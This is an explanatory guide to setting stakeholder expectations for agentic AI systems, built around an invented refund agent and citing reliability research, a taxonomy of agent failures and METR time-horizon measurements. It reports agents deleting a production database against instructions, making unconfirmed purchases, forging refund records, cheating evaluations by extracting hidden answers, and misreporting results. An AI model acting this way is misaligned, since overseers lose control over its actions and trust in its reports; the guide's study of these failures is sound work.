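# Managing stakeholder expectations about the reliability and autonomy of agentic AI systems

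## What AI agents are and why a good demonstration does not show dependability

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to pursue a goal over several steps. While a chatbot can explain a shop's refund policy, an agent can also look up the order, apply the policy and pay the money back. Companies now use agents to write software, answer customers, resolve IT requests and draft credit assessments. Because agents act, their mistakes can change things outside the conversation, such as a bank balance or a database. Managing expectations means making sure that the people who approve an agent, pay for it, work with it or are affected by its decisions have a roughly accurate picture of how often it gets things right and how much it does without asking. Many of them first see the agent in a demonstration, which is a poor guide to both.

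AI agents have no agreed definition, as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority notes in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework instead lists common features: some independent planning, decision-making and action, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. The official American description, in NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), is more technical: at least one generative AI model, plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools. Sellers use the word more loosely. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) collected 102 products marketed as agents, and they warn that many products with that label may lack the properties that distinguish an agent, such as acting in an environment rather than only producing text. A buyer can usually tell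 whether a product is an agent by asking which tools it can call and what each tool can change.

### One refund, step by step

A hypothetical furniture retailer, whose figures here are all invented, wants an agent to handle refund requests. A customer writes that a table arrived with a cracked leg and asks for the money back. This message and the retailer's standing instructions give the agent its goal, which is to settle the claim under the refund policy.

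The model then produces a plan: find the order, check the return period, check the damage, and pay or refuse. Next, it makes a tool call by writing a request in a fixed format, with the name of the order-lookup tool and the customer's order number. The surrounding software performs the lookup and returns the result as text: one oak table, $240, delivered nine days ago. The model reads this and picks its next step. The policy allows thirty days, so it asks the customer for a photograph, and when the photograph shows the crack, it calls the payment tool for $240. If the record had shown two tables and the customer had not said which one was broken, the agent might have asked or escalated, which means handing the decision to a person.

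Each step depends on how the model interpreted the previous one. If it opens the wrong order, it can follow the rest of the procedure correctly and still pay the wrong sum. Only the last call moved any money, so a mistake caught before then would have wasted little more than time. Much of the later work on limits and approvals involves finding calls like that last one.

### Capability, reliability, autonomy and oversight

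Capability is what an agent can do at least some of the time under favourable conditions. If the refund agent settles the cracked-leg claim correctly once, in front of the directors, it has that capability.

Reliability is how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely the agent does its work. A reliable refund agent settles the same claim correctly on Tuesday as it did on Monday, copes when the customer words the claim informally, signals doubt about claims it is likely to get wrong, and keeps any errors small. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws these four parts from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and treats them as independent of raw capability. A system can therefore be very capable but unreliable, or highly reliable within modest limits.

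*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) defines agent reliability more narrowly, as assurance that an agent will operate within intended bounds and limits. By that standard alone, an agent that is meant to escalate claims when unsure could count as reliable even if it escalated every claim and did no useful work. Suppliers who promise reliability should therefore say which kind they mean.

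Autonomy is how much an agent may decide and do without a person's approval. The refund agent has some autonomy if it may pay claims under $100 on its own. IMDA separates autonomy from "action-space", the range of actions an agent's tools and permissions allow. An agent that can issue refunds of any size but needs a clerk's approval for each one has a wide action-space and very little autonomy.

Oversight means the ways people or automated checks review, stop or correct an agent. At the retailer, a clerk approves every claim of $100 or more, and a supervisor can switch off the payment tool.

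An agent's capability and reliability are facts that someone has to establish, while the organisation chooses the agent's autonomy and oversight. "It can handle refunds" describes only capability, though it sounds like a claim about all four.

### Who needs an answer, and to what

A stakeholder is anyone who decides on, pays for, supervises, supplies or regulates the agent, or is affected by its actions. Six groups matter in most deployments, and each still has a different question after seeing the same demonstration.

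| Stakeholder | The question that needs an answer |
|---|---|
| Executives | Is the work it saves worth the cost, the supervision and the possible harm, and who answers for it? |
| Product owners, who turn the business aim into a working system | Which cases may it handle, and what must it achieve before it handles more? |
| Reviewers | Which decisions will reach me, what will I see of each, and how much time will I have? |
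| Customers | Am I dealing with an agent, what can it do to my order, and how do I reach a person? |
| Suppliers | What will the buyer use it for, and which failures are ours to fix? |
| Regulators | Who is accountable, and what record shows that people could step in? |

IMDA divides the duties similarly. Leaders set the goals, the permitted uses and the limits on data. Product teams build, test and monitor the agent and teach people to use it. Contracts should state what outside suppliers are responsible for, but the organisation that deploys the agent stays accountable for its actions.

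*Human-AI Agent Interaction in a Business Context* (2026) surveyed people who work with agents. They ranked human control as the most important principle in a business setting, ahead of reliability, safety and robustness. Their expectations about privacy varied with role and use. An executive who answers every concern with an accuracy figure may not be addressing human control, the principle participants ranked first.

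### Why a demonstration misleads

If an agent completes a refund on stage and nobody has faked it, the demonstration proves that the agent can complete that refund. Most of what an audience concludes beyond this depends on conditions the presenter arranged.

In a demonstration, the presenter chooses the task. Suman Debnath, an engineer with long experience of distributed systems, gives an example in an interview with Chaney (2026), *Why AI Agents Fail in Production and How to Build Reliable Ones*. The user in a demonstration asks for a meeting at 3 p.m., while a real user asks for one next week, but not on Tuesday, so the agent has to work out time zones, several calendars and an exception. At the retailer, the demonstration claim concerns one table and one clear photograph, but the real queue includes a customer who bought two tables, returned one, and paid partly with a gift card.

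Demonstration tasks also tend to be short, and adding steps lowers the chance of success more than people tend to expect. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, and the steps succeed or fail independently, it has about a 48% chance (0.9^7) of getting seven in a row right. *The Demo-to-Production Cliff* (2026) calculates that at 95% per step, a twenty-step process finishes without a failure only about 36% of the time. These figures are illustrations, not measurements. Real steps are not independent: an agent may notice an error and retry, which helps, or build on it, which makes things worse. Still, a flawless three-step demonstration is weak evidence that an agent can dependably complete a twenty-step job.

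The presenter has often chosen the run as well. Suppose the refund agent settles a certain claim correctly 70% of the time (an invented rate). A presenter who records three attempts and shows the best one will have a success to show about 97% of the time, because all three attempts fail only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). The audience then sees a flawless run from an agent that fails 30% of the time, even though nobody has lied. Rabanser and colleagues gave agents built on 15 models the same tasks five times each, with deliberate randomness set to zero where the model allowed it, and found that agents able to solve a task often failed to do so consistently. A single successful run cannot show this inconsistency. How many runs are needed to support a stated success rate is a question for the trial.

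Demonstrations also use clean data, whereas in real use customers mistype order numbers and couriers' systems time out. Rabanser and colleagues tested for such trouble by injecting faults, changing data formats and rewording instructions. Most models coped well with the technical faults. Surprisingly, rewording caused more trouble. It could lower performance even when the meaning of an instruction stayed the same, although the effect varied a good deal between models. A shop with thousands of customers will run into this weakness daily, even though a presenter who has rehearsed a request is unlikely to see it.

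The presenter can also step in. Someone who knows the agent well is watching every move, ready to rephrase a request or stop a payment, so the audience sees what the agent and an expert supervisor can do together. Shome and colleagues studied people working without that help. They asked 31 people who were new to agents to plan a holiday, make slides or decide how to spend $2,000 on their own development, using the commercial agents Operator and Manus. The researchers had picked simple, doable tasks, and participants generally completed them and came away impressed. But participants still struggled with agents whose abilities did not match what they had imagined and which produced more messages than they could comfortably follow.

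Finally, mistakes in a demonstration do no harm, because the money goes to a test account. In live use, the severity of errors matters as much as their number, but an average success rate does not distinguish a badly formatted reply from a deleted file. This matters to retailers because when Rabanser and colleagues examined agents in a simulated customer-service setting, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common kind of violation across all the models.

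A good demonstration can mislead partly because of how people generalise from it. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) asked respondents to estimate how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, then to revise their estimate after seeing its answer to a different question. From nearly 19,000 such judgements, the paper concludes that where the stakes are high, short interactions leave people overconfident about the largest models. Generalising this way works tolerably well with human colleagues, since somebody who can do multivariable calculus can nearly always do the single-variable kind, but a model may manage the harder task and fail the easier one. The study dates from 2024 and covers only single answers to test questions, so its figures are weak evidence about current agents, but people probably still generalise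 in the same way.

### Expectations that are too high, and too low

Excessive trust in AI agents has caused damage. Rabanser and colleagues note that Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and that OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. They write that internal assessments had judged both agents capable.

High expectations can also lead to abandoned projects. In *What Your AI Dashboard Won't Show You*, Basu describes a sequence he has seen repeatedly while working in Oracle's cloud business: a team builds something like an agent in a sandbox, executives see a demonstration, the project gets a budget, and nothing ships. He cites figures that 79% of organisations report some adoption of agents and 11% run them in production. The gap between these figures is weaker evidence than his account of the pattern, because the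 figures are second-hand and "some adoption" could include trials that are going well.

Companies that expect too little of agents also lose out, because they don't hand over work that agents could do, though these losses seldom make the news. IMDA reports that Dayos, a business software company, replaced its IT ticketing system with an agent. The agent resolves about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer. It proposes fixes for another 30%, which an engineer must approve, and does not touch the remaining 10%. Dayos estimates that it saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. A company that had looked only at the riskiest tenth of its tickets might well have rejected the agent altogether.

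Larger organisations also get useful work from agents while people make the decisions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* reports that each week Stripe merges more than 1,300 code changes written by agents, after human review. In *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, Lorica (2026) describes agents at Duke Energy that coordinate simulations for planning the electrical grid, while engineers review the results and decide. He adds that most published results come from vendors or the companies themselves, and the Dayos and Stripe figures have that weakness.

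*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) provides more independent evidence from a survey of practitioners about 86 agents in production or pilot use. Higher productivity was a reason for building the agent in 80% of cases, and 68% of the agents ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. Reliability was the developers' biggest challenge. These results suggest that an agent can be worth using well before people would trust it to work unsupervised. The survey dates from 2025, so whether agents still need such tight limits is a question to consider when choosing how much autonomy to give them.

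Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. Suppose the retailer receives 1,000 claims a week (again an invented figure). If the agent drafts decisions and clerks check them, the 100 bad drafts are a nuisance, provided the clerks catch them. If the agent pays claims on its own, the 100 wrong decisions take effect immediately. An executive would therefore be mistaken to either approve full autonomy or cancel the project on the basis of the 90% figure alone.

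### The order of the work

Gartner's *From Demo to Production* (2026), a webinar from the research firm, starts from the principle that an agent's autonomy must be earned through demonstrated reliability. For the furniture retailer, that implies an order:

1. Write down what the agent should do, what it must never do, and which errors the business could live with. Doing this before anyone looks at a score keeps the score from becoming the requirement.
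2. Read benchmark results and supplier claims against that description.
3. Measure reliability separately from average success, on claims like the retailer's own.
4. Run a trial on real claims. It can begin as a shadow run, in which the software records the agent's decisions without carrying them out.
5. Choose how much the agent may do without approval, claim type by claim type.
6. Design oversight for the rest, and check that the reviewers have the time and information to do it.
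7. Decide on release by comparing the results with thresholds that the retailer fixed before the trial began.
8. Tell staff, customers and the other groups what to expect, and correct the account as live results come in.

The retailer returns to step 3 whenever the model changes, even if the supplier describes the new model as better. Some teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept old models running beside new ones because an upgrade could break a working agent.

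## Writing down what the agent is expected to do and how it should behave

A statement of expectations is a short document that sets out which tasks an agent should do, how it may do them and how often it may go wrong. The rules on how the agent works need as much care as the rest, because an agent can finish a task and still violate the user's expectations. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a coding agent for a couple of small changes, planning to review them before they are published. The agent makes the changes and publishes them immediately, which the user never agreed to, even if the changes are good.

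The paper calls this an agentic delegation failure, meaning that an agent acting on somebody's behalf departs from that person's expectations of how it should do the task. An agent's conduct can be a failure in this sense even if the task succeeds, and a poor result counts only if the agent's behaviour caused it. A retailer that writes down only an accuracy target leaves out all such failures.

### What users complain about

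To find out what such failures look like, Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They sorted 120 posts about failures into categories by hand, then had a language model search larger samples for kinds of failure they had missed, which added six categories. They excluded outages and complaints that a model wasn't clever enough, so the categories cover conduct rather than competence. In a final pass, the language model found 4,367 posts that described at least one failure, with 6,623 separate instances in total.

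The resulting taxonomy, which the researchers call MANDATE, has 23 categories in seven groups. The retail examples below are invented.

| Group | Share of instances | Largest category in the group | What it might look like at the furniture retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination and resource failure (3 categories) | 29.0% | Running on without progress (15.4%) | The agent queries a courier's broken tracking system all night |
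| Adherence failure (4) | 26.8% | Ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%) | It pays before the customer has sent the required photograph |
| Misrepresentation (4) | 17.3% | Reporting actions it never took (10.3%) | It tells a customer the money is on its way but has paid nothing |
| Autonomy boundary failure (6) | 15.7% | Doing work outside the task (7.5%) | It settles the claim and also cancels the customer's other order |
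| Social norm violation (4) | 6.8% | Sounding surer than the evidence allows (3.6%) | It promises a refund before checking the order |
| Exposure of information (1) | 2.5% | The same | It shows one customer another's address |
| Deceptive optimization (1) | 1.9% | The same | It closes unsettled claims to meet a target for speed |

The largest group concerns wasted time and money, which a first draft of a statement could easily leave out. Over the 18 months, the share of adherence failures fell from about 31% to 21%, while the share of termination and resource failures grew. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models have become better at following instructions and that users have responded by giving them longer jobs.

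The percentages describe what Reddit users chose to write about, not how often failures occur. People tend to post about what is unusual or infuriating. Coding dominates the sample, and two of the eight communities supplied 57% of the posts. The language model also missed about a third of the failures in a sample that researchers checked by hand, although it was nearly always right about those it flagged. The retailer can use the categories as a list of things to consider, but it should ignore their ranking when deciding what matters for refunds.

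### Serious failures may be the hardest to notice

In July and August 2026 the same researchers surveyed 73 people who use agents often. Each participant read five scenarios of about 150 words, each covering a different one of the 23 categories. For each scenario, they recorded whether the failure had ever happened to them, how serious it was, and how easy it was to notice. Those who had never experienced the failure gave their best guess.

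Of the 17 participants who considered agents that give in to a user despite contrary evidence, 15 had encountered one, but only one in 14 had seen an agent expose private information. Participants rated exposing private information and bypassing security controls as the most serious failures.

Participants tended to rate the more serious categories of failure as harder to notice. The rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exact opposites. Failures rated both serious and hard to notice included bypassing security controls, taking consequential actions without asking, and reporting actions that never happened.

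Some of this pattern may reflect who answered. People who had never experienced a failure tended to rate it as more serious and harder to notice than people who had, so rare failures would tend to get worse ratings on both. The ratings are also opinions, since nobody measured how often users missed failures. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, and nearly half of the participants worked in software engineering, so refund clerks might judge differently.

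Still, the retailer shouldn't assume that someone will happen to notice a serious failure. For each serious failure, the statement should name a record that would reveal it and that is kept by a system other than the agent. For example, the agent might report that it has paid a customer when it hasn't. Its own summary is useless for checking this, but the payment system's ledger will show whether the money moved.

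### Interviewing people with concrete scenarios

Asking a group of stakeholders what could go wrong may not be a good way to collect their expectations. Before showing participants any scenarios, Mittal and colleagues' survey asked them to describe a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific delegation failure, and their accounts covered 14 of the 23 categories. After reading the scenarios, at least one participant reported having experienced each category. Nobody had mentioned excessive flattery and apology unprompted, but 13 of the 16 people who considered it said it had happened to them.

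The comparison is slightly biased against recall, because the opening question called for one incident while the scenarios each covered five categories. Still, if recall tracked experience, people should have mentioned the most common failures most often. The correlation between how common a failure was and how often people mentioned it was −0.06, which is close to zero. This measure is rough because there were few accounts spread over many categories, but it is hard to read it as support for relying on memory.

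So the retailer should use scenarios when it interviews people. One scenario in the study is about refunds. The researchers wrote it with a language model from real users' reports. An agent is issuing refunds correctly through a payment system when the company changes the system's access keys as a routine security measure. The payment tool starts to return errors. Instead of stopping, the agent edits the refund records directly in the database, so they show refunds that no customer received. The user finds out only in a routine audit.

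The interviewer might read this to a refund clerk, an accountant and someone who handles complaints, and ask each of them four things:

1. Has anything like this happened here, whether with an agent, older software or a person?
2. How bad would it be?
3. How would we find out?
4. What should the agent have done instead?

The answer to the fourth question can usually become a rule. Here the accountant would probably want the agent to stop, tell a clerk, and never touch the refund records. It still makes sense to begin with an open question, since people may raise problems that nobody has listed. After pilot studies, the researchers limited each person to five categories, and the median participant still took 42 minutes, so the retailer should divide the scenarios among its interviewees.

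*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of research on building agents, reports that comparative evidence is still lacking on how effective such interviews are or how completely they capture expectations. Using scenarios is a sensible inference from what people failed to remember, and it takes little effort to try.

### From vague lines to testable ones

The furniture retailer now receives 10,000 refund requests a month, and each wrong decision costs it an average of $200 in mistaken payments, staff time and lost business. These figures, like all the others in the retailer's statement, are invented. The first draft of the statement reads: "The agent handles refunds quickly and accurately, and escalates where appropriate." Nobody would object to this line, but it is too vague for anyone to show that the agent had broken it. A line is testable if two people who compare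 it with the record of a case would agree on whether the agent complied.

| Part of the statement | Vague line | Testable line |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks included and excluded | Handles refund requests | Handles requests about items delivered in the past 30 days. Passes on any case that involves an injury, suspected fraud or a business customer. |
| Permitted actions | Issues refunds where appropriate | Pays sums under $100, and only to the original payment method. Prepares larger payments for a clerk to approve. Never edits order or payment records. |
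| Acceptable errors | Is highly accurate | Decides wrongly to pay in at most 1.5% of requests, and wrongly to refuse in at most 0.5%. Never pays without a required approval. |
| When to ask a person | Escalates when unsure | Asks the customer which item is broken if the order has several that match. Goes to a clerk if a required record is missing. Passes on at most 15% of eligible claims under $100. |
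| What to report | Keeps good records | Records the order number, policy rule, evidence and payment reference for every decision. Staff compare these with the payment ledger daily. |
| Time and cost | Works efficiently | Decides or hands over within ten minutes of the customer's last message. Tries a failed tool at most three times. Uses at most $0.50 of computing per request. |

Before adding a task to the agent's list, the team should ask whether it needs an agent at all. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, propose that a team write down why simpler software won't do and set in advance the measurable improvement that would justify the extra complexity. Their example is a hospital agent that must cut discharge delays by at least 20% over 90 patient episodes. They also consider a code-review agent and reject it because the steps are predictable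 and an agent would gain little. If the retailer finds that a fixed rule can settle returns of unopened chairs, those returns should come off the agent's list.

In their templates, Arora and colleagues sort an agent's actions into three tiers: those it may take alone, those it may only propose, and those it may never take. They drew on advice from two senior practitioners, and nobody has yet tested the templates on working systems. Still, the third tier is valuable because it makes people write down prohibitions they would otherwise take for granted.

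Writing a prohibition down doesn't enforce it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a boundary is only a statement of intent if no available mechanism can enforce it. IMDA prefers access controls to instructions in a prompt. At the retailer, the payment tool itself should reject any sum of $100 or more that lacks a clerk's approval, so the limit holds even when the agent misreads its instructions.

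"Escalates when unsure" can refer to several different situations. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) separates clarifying, abstaining and escalating. An agent clarifies when the request is ambiguous, for example when an order contains two matching tables. It abstains when it lacks the evidence for a decision, and says what is missing. It escalates when an accountable person ought to decide, perhaps because the sum is large. If the retailer records all three as escalations, a high escalation rate could result from unclear customer messages or an order database outage, which need quite different remedies.

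The distinction also guards against the easily overlooked mistake of treating a failed lookup as proof that a delivery didn't happen. If the courier's system doesn't respond, the agent has learned nothing about whether the table arrived, but it might pay as if the table hadn't. Song would have the agent abstain or escalate, and name the missing record. Even a lookup that succeeds and finds nothing proves non-delivery only if the database covers every delivery.

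The limit of 15% on claims passed to clerks keeps the agent from meeting the other lines by escalating everything.

Limits on time and cost matter because an agent without a stopping rule may retry a broken tool indefinitely. Arora and colleagues count the choice to "keep trying" as a requirements decision. *Agent Contracts* (2026) lists four common grounds for ending a task whether or not it has succeeded: the agent has used up its budget, its time has run out, someone has cancelled the task, or an unrecoverable error has occurred. The retailer's limit of $0.50 per request would cap computing costs at $5,000 a month. The statement should also specify that the case then goes to a clerk with a note of what the agent has already done.

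### Setting an error rate for each type of error

At 10,000 requests a month, every percentage point of error means 100 wrong decisions and costs $20,000. The retailer's two limits add up to 2%, or 200 wrong decisions and $40,000 a month. An executive who would approve "98% accurate" may hesitate at $40,000, so it is better to discuss the cost before the agent goes live.

Whether $40,000 is too much depends on how often the clerks make mistakes now. If they already get 3% of requests wrong, the limit would be an improvement, but if they get 1% wrong, it would double the damage. The retailer should recheck a sample of the clerks' past decisions before it sets the limit. It should also count a wrong recommendation as an error even when a clerk catches it, because otherwise the agent will look more accurate than it is.

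The limits differ by type of error because the consequences differ. Overpaying a customer costs the retailer money, but if the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer may have a legal right to it, and the retailer can't blame the software. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, mentions refunds as a use for agents and says the business is responsible if its agent does something illegal.

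A single average can also hide a change for the worse. Song describes a new version of an agent that raises accuracy from 86% to 91% but adds 4% more failures on a compliance rule, such as leaks of personal data. The person running the service wouldn't favour this version despite its higher average. Song's template therefore sets separate targets of 100% for rules about safety and abstention and at least 95% for quality. Both targets apply to repeated runs of the same case, so an agent that obeys a safety rule in four runs out of five misses the target.

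The retailer shouldn't simply copy these numbers. Song is an independent researcher whose main business example is hypothetical, and the 95% is a template value. An agent that got 5% of refund requests wrong would cost this retailer $100,000 a month. Keeping the numbers separate is useful because it stops good performance on ordinary claims from making up for an unauthorised payment.

### Revising the statement without moving the goalposts

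The first version of the written expectations will have gaps. *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents* (Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 36 practitioners, describes a common pattern in which teams build an agent, watch what it does, and discover what they should have asked for. One team's log-analysis agent took its role as an "analyst" too literally and began writing scripts to scan computers outside the company. Another team reviewed its agent's failures and added a requirement against unfounded confidence, and the product manager delayed the release.

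The pattern isn't universal. One practitioner on a small, well-defined project got the requirements nearly right at the start, and Cannavale and colleagues expect the pattern to be weaker in heavily regulated fields, where more has to be settled in advance. The study also relies entirely on practitioners' accounts of their own work.

Their account is hard to reconcile with the advice to fix thresholds before testing. If the requirements may change once the team has seen the agent at work, a team under pressure can change them until the agent passes. For example, if a trial shows the refund agent wrongly refusing 1% of requests, the team could raise the limit from 0.5% to 1%, and the agent would pass without having improved.

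The retailer can freely allow a new rule after a surprising failure, provided that it tests the agent again under that rule. Before loosening a limit after a bad score, it should require a written reason that doesn't depend on the score, such as evidence that a wrong refusal costs less than it had assumed. The head of customer service, who has to answer for refunds, should approve both kinds of change. Song likewise has the business owner approve the intended behaviour, with support from experts in the work. Song also has each rule keep its number permanently, even after the team retires it, so that anyone reading an old test result can find the rule the agent had to meet at the time.

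## What benchmark scores, supplier claims and failure statistics do and do not promise

Once the furniture retailer has written down its limits, suppliers will probably respond with benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring the results. Benchmarks are useful for comparing models because every model is tested on the same tasks. But whoever built the benchmark chose which tasks to include, what counts as success and how many attempts to allow, and a buyer might have chosen differently. The failure statistics that sceptics quote depend on the same kinds of choices.

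### How METR calculates a time horizon

One of the best-known measures of AI agents is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary mean. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
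2. The agent attempts each task six times. Most tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the results.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results. The curve predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs, and it falls as tasks get longer.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

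The curve uses the logarithm of human time, so each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by the same factor. In an invented example, an agent has a 50% horizon of eight hours and its odds halve with each doubling. Its odds on a task that takes a person *t* hours are then 8/*t* to 1. For a two-hour task, that is 4 to 1, or 80%, so the 80% horizon is two hours. A 99% success rate requires odds of 99 to 1, which the curve reaches only for tasks of about five minutes or less.

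METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The retailer allows wrong decisions in at most 2% of requests, so it needs to know about the part of the curve where METR has the least evidence.

The time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often mistake it for the length of time an agent can work alone. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can do a day of somebody's job. The people METR timed knew little about the project beforehand, like a new hire or a freelancer, and their tasks had clear instructions and checkable answers. METR has found that agents do worse on messier work.

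A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If refunds follow a similar pattern, the retailer's agent may handle some kinds of claim reliably and keep failing at others however many times it retries.

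Repeating a task doesn't make it a longer task. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Likewise, if a clerk needs six minutes for a refund request, 10,000 requests a month are still a six-minute task. An agent's ability to complete a week-long programming project is therefore only indirect evidence of how well it would handle refund requests.

### The November 2026 update

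*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure. At the time, the best models had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes, and the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, presumably at the 50% point that METR usually headlines. The horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year.

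At that pace, a horizon quoted in last year's sales presentation is badly out of date. But doubling the horizon doesn't necessarily halve the failure rate. In the invented example, if the 50% horizon rises from eight hours to sixteen, failures on a two-hour task fall from 20% to 11%, which is still far above the retailer's limit.

The update also included work that depends on judgment, where the results were weaker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. Models designed new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even so, METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year ago were clearly below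 it. For the retailer, checking whether an order falls within 30 days resembles the work on which models have improved fastest, but deciding whether a scratch counts as damage may not.

The exact horizons are uncertain. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It is therefore safer to rely on the trend than on any model's exact number of hours.

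Even the trend needs careful interpretation for short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take people about two minutes and those that take about 30. Many office tasks fall in that range. If the same pattern holds for them, the time a clerk spends on a claim is a poor guide to how hard it will be for an agent.

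Workplace results may be much weaker than benchmark results. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI. Naam's ratios imply that in September the 80% horizon was about 12 minutes on OpenAI's internal work and nine minutes on Google's, compared with 26.7 hours in the benchmark projection. He derived that projection from a different index, so it isn't a METR measurement. He also responds to the objection that some of the workplace tasks may have been impossible. The size of the gap is debatable, but its direction agrees with METR's findings about messy work.

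### How the scoring of cheating changed an estimate

An agent can earn a good score by tricking the program that checks its answers. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about hidden tests.

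METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways from the same runs:

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest of the three estimates is more than 20 times the lowest, although the model's behavior was the same in all three cases. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR considers none of the three estimates a robust measurement.

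The retailer's equivalent would be an agent that marks claims as settled without settling them. It would get full marks on a test that counted claims marked as settled, but not on one that checked the payment ledger. A buyer who sees only the final percentage can't tell which kind of test the supplier ran.

Models from the same supplier can differ greatly in how readily they break the rules, so the supplier's name seems a poor guide to a model's behaviour. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model that faces a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when it ran without its production safeguards, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did.

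Capability scores may not show the difference either. OpenAI reports scores of 72.7% for Sol and 74.1% for Astra on the coding benchmark DeepSWE. A buyer who compared Sol and Astra only on DeepSWE could not tell that one of them overstepped its limits nearly half the time in the other test.

These rates come from OpenAI's own test, so a rate of zero doesn't mean Astra would never misbehave when it handles refunds. METR believes the prompts and exact wording of a task can also affect how often a model cheats. An agent that never cheats when it has little opportunity might do so when it can edit the records used to judge its work. The rates are more useful for deciding which models need closer checks.

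### What happens under stricter tests

The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. In its October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Yet Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch would have rejected or sent back any of these pieces of work if an employee had handed it in.

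A single mistake can undo otherwise competent work. In one example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these blanks as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only the conclusion would have been misled, so the reviewer had to understand the experiment.

Epoch tested six newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none produced work that Epoch would accept from its staff, not even the two that ranked highest on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

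Epoch's results slightly understate what AI can do, because Epoch removes tasks once AI can do them. It dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began to produce acceptable charts on the first try most of the time, and it now partly automates that step. A test that keeps only unsolved tasks will always make AI look incapable of the work. The tasks also come from one research organisation, and handling refunds probably requires less originality than they do.

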